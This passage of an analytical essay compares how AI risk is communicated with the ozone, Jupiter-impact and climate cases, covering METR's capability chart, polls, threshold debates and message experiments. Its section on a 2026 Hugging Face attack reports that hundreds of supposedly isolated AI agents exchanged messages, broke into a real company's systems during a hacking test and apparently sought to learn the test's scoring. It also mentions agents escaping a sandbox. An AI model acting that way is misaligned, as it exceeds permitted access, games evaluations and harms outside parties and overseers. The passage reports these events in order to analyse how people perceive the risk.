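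The models did worse when success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that METR rated one recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR had only a few such tasks, so it is hard to tell how quickly models are improving at them.

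The companies' internal figures suggest a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The 50 per cent horizon on this work would therefore be a few hours at most, far short of a week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such data with extrapolations from METR's chart at an 80 per cent success rate. According to Faisal, Naam finds the extrapolations 33 times too high for Google and 41 times too high for OpenAI.

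Naam's criticism is fair when applied to people who treat the chart as a forecast of office work, but his multiples depend on the companies' estimates of task length and on which tasks their staff chose to give the agents. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled from 23 per cent between March and October. Progress on real work is evidently quick, though it starts from a much lower level than the chart suggests.

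In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly that the tasks are unrealistic, because a computer has to be able to mark them and few of them penalize mistakes, and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. The sampling problem matters less for the trend than for the level. If those people were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. Witkin also worries that the chart won over experts so easily because it made a story they already accepted look rigorous. The chart has become an emblem, and like the hockey stick, it attracts critics who might have ignored a duller graph.

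Another problem with the chart as a warning is that it measures ability rather than harm. Nobody could have taken the falling ozone line from Halley Bay for good news. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of the Indian Express article, calls METR's chart a "Rorschach test" because enthusiasts see a coming triumph in it and worriers see a catastrophe. Fox writes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a policymaker with time for only one indicator should arguably follow this one. That policymaker would learn how fast AI is improving at software, but not how dangerous it is or what to do.

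### Four cases compared

| | Ozone | Jupiter | Temperature graph | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed quantity | Total ozone in Dobson units | Size and orbit of each object | Difference from an average temperature | None, though METR and the companies have candidates |
| Threshold | 220 DU, a convention from 1990 | 1 km wide for the first search | None on the graph | Companies set their own, and experts dispute whether one has passed |
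| Something to look at | False-colour maps | Dark marks visible in small telescopes | A curve | Robots, logos and a chart of ability |
| Familiar name | "Ozone hole" | "Scars" | "Hockey stick", which is not alarming | "Rogue AI", "superintelligence" |
| Route to bodily harm | Ultraviolet light and skin cancer | Blast, dust and failed harvests | Heat, floods and crop losses | Several, from attacks on computer systems to loss of control |
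| Known cause | Unproven at the signing in 1987, proven soon after | Known | Known, mostly from other evidence | Partly understood |
| Available remedy | Stop making CFCs | Search, then deflect | Burn less fossil fuel, at great cost | Disputed |
| Repetition | Every spring | Rare, with later impacts much less famous | New temperatures every year | Several incidents in 2026, each different |

AI risk has many pictures and some familiar words, but none of them represents a measured danger. The larger gaps in its column are in the rows for the quantity, the threshold and the remedy.

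The rows also differ in importance, and four cases are too few to show which matter most. The asteroid search was cheap and industry could eventually afford the ozone treaty's remedy, while the remedy for climate change is expensive and has come slowly. This fits the view that remedies matter more than images. But ozone also had the clearest link to a disease people feared, so a supporter of Ungar's argument could point to that row instead.

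### The case for a missing image

Some people conclude from the ozone story that AI risk needs an image like the ozone hole. The worst outcomes have never happened, so nobody can recall one, and figures about model capabilities mean little to most people. A striking picture of a real measurement could give people something to think of when they hear the warning. Without one, they argue, the public has too vague an idea of the danger, or is too calm about it, to demand controls, and governments delay them.

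The public does not seem calm about AI in 2026. The Los Angeles Times article reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Most respondents had presumably never seen a time-horizon chart.

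Polls like these are weaker evidence about salience. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still vote entirely on the price of food. The answers also depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac found 73 per cent of Americans concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported by The Pulse of NH, only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Both figures may be accurate, because a person can be concerned about something without thinking it very likely. An image might still move AI up the list of issues people vote on.

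The fight over data centres offers some support for that idea. These large buildings full of computers that run AI are the one part of the technology that a voter can drive past, and they are easy to photograph. About two thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, according to The Pulse of NH, and even more oppose building them in their own communities. The Los Angeles Times article describes data centres as a prominent issue in major political races. But they also bring local problems, such as noise and demand for electricity, which would give neighbours a reason to object however the buildings looked and which have little to do with losing control of AI.

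If many voters already want controls, the delay may come between their demands and a decision. Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. A better image of the danger might put more pressure on him, but his objection about China would remain.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

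The attack left no visible mark like a scar on Jupiter. It took place on servers, and its traces were mainly records of messages and commands. Photographs could show an office or a logo but not the attack itself, so reporters had to convey it with numbers and names.

AFP's headline was *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*. The number is vivid because it brings a crowd to mind, but it is a poor guide to the danger. One person can start 700 copies of a program about as easily as seven, and the number doesn't show how much damage they did. The 70,000 messages exchanged between supposedly separate agents were better evidence about the wider hazard, because such an exchange would have been very unlikely if the controls had worked.

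Fortune used the phrase "rogue AI attack" in August. After another incident in September, it wrote in a headline that agents "escaped a secure 'sandbox'", a sealed-off place to run software. Both phrases bring to mind something that wanted to get away. METR's explanation was less dramatic, since the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. That may be more worrying than a rebellion, because a great many AI systems pursue scores in training, but it takes a paragraph to explain rather than a single word like "rogue".

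Some coverage did connect the attack to a wider danger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* said in November that the world was grappling with the security risks of autonomous agents after several hacking incidents. It presented Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for companies to slow down together as a response to those incidents. The incidents had signal value, in the sense used for Three Mile Island.

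It is less clear what the public took from them. Hacking topped the list of dangers in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, with 73 per cent seeing a high risk that AI would hack secure systems. We would expect this if people had learned mainly about hacking rather than about AI escaping control in general. But people feared hackers long before July, and a single poll can't measure the change. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, summarised that university's results by saying that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. If so, many had not learned what the word "rogue" was meant to convey. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious in September.

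The clearest response came from OpenAI's staff, who did not need a picture because they had access to the records of the incident and the measurement could directly affect their decisions. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, and that it rose significantly faster after the company responded to the incident. However, OpenAI has an interest in appearing responsible, and it attributes the rise partly to new hires.

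### Disagreement about thresholds and remedies

A rival explanation for slow action is that governments have not agreed on a threshold or a response. Anthropic's own rules, for example, include both. The threshold is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, and Anthropic planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it let METR spend 11 weeks checking.

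METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is in the middle of that range, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought it looked as if the company already had. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions from the public version, so outsiders could not check them the way amateurs could check the marks on Jupiter.

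Rodriguez found "twice as fast" hard to grasp and tried to make it feel real. She recalled that Claude was a chatbot in late 2023 and two years later could build a whole messaging app in more than 30 hours of unsupervised work. She compared this with a single year's progress that ended with AI helping to settle an 87-year-old mathematical problem. The comparison would sound just as impressive if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, so it did not help settle which side of the line Anthropic was on. METR's estimate also covers only tasks that are easy to measure.

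OpenAI has proposed a much duller quantity. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, it published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved and suggested using this to pace the industry. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (typical probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next)

The "typical" probability here is the geometric mean. A perplexity of 8 means that the model did as well as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, and lower is better. A measure can be useful in regulation even if, like perplexity, it would never make a front page. The Montreal Protocol controlled quantities of CFCs that few people could picture. Perplexity's weaknesses are that the score depends on which text the company uses and how it divides that text into pieces, and that nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes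 when its perplexity drops by a tenth, whereas physicists could calculate how much more ultraviolet light would get through a thinner ozone layer.

The ozone case only partly supports the view that thresholds come first. Governments signed the protocol three years before anyone adopted the 220 DU line, and they deliberately left the ozone hole out of their argument. But they agreed on which chemicals to cut and how to count them. AI has no comparable agreement so far. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's voluntary slowdown, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. In early December, Zvi's *AI #197* described a new essay by Amodei with a five-part plan for legislation. The plan would give governments something more definite to accept or refuse.

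The lack of vivid images may also make agreement harder to reach. If the public understood the danger, it might push governments towards a common position, much as alarm about the ozone hole may have made delegates less willing to wait for proof. But on present evidence, the lack of agreement seems to be the bigger obstacle, because public concern is already high and the people who disagree about the slowdown know the facts well.

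Others argue that more vivid images would do harm. The response to METR's chart in May 2026 is a fair example. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus describes Twitter filling with panic after METR added a model called Claude Mythos at about 16 hours. He points out that the chart covers only software tasks and that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar. METR's own staff have complained too. Sydney Von Arx, quoted by the writer Derek Thompson, said there were "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph".

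Marcus was right about what the chart measures, but the panic is not evidence that the danger was small. An image can lead people to the right level of concern for the wrong reason, and that concern may collapse once somebody explains the mistake.

### Experiments on AI-risk messages

Some researchers fear that dramatic warnings about the end of humanity distract from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how much various dangers worried them.

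The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People remained much more concerned about immediate harms whichever headlines they read. Fabrizio Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich release that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

With so many participants, the study is good evidence that one kind of worry does not simply replace the other in a reader's mind. Dramatic warnings could still crowd out other subjects in newspapers and parliaments, because a newspaper has only one main headline a day and a parliament can debate only so many bills. Hoes and Gilardi also tested words rather than pictures and measured worry shortly after a single exposure.

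In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would get people to act. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the warnings to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about harms that affect people's everyday lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

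The results agree with the polls of late 2026, in which 65 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. But the team's members work in advocacy and communications, and the sample was not large for comparing several messages. If 1,063 people were split evenly among four messages, two messages would have to differ by about 8.5 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The claim that extinction warnings do not mobilise people also dates from November 2025, before the hacking incidents and the call for a slowdown by the heads of AI companies.

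A message about jobs may win more support, but for a different policy. A voter who fears for a truck driver's job might ask for retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop AI agents from breaking out of a test. Campaigners who want controls on the most capable models would face the reverse of the confusion over the ozone hole and global warming, where people had the right general worry but attached it to the wrong cause. Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that campaigners could describe both dangers without weakening concern about either, although no experiment has yet followed the same people long enough to see what they ask their governments to do.
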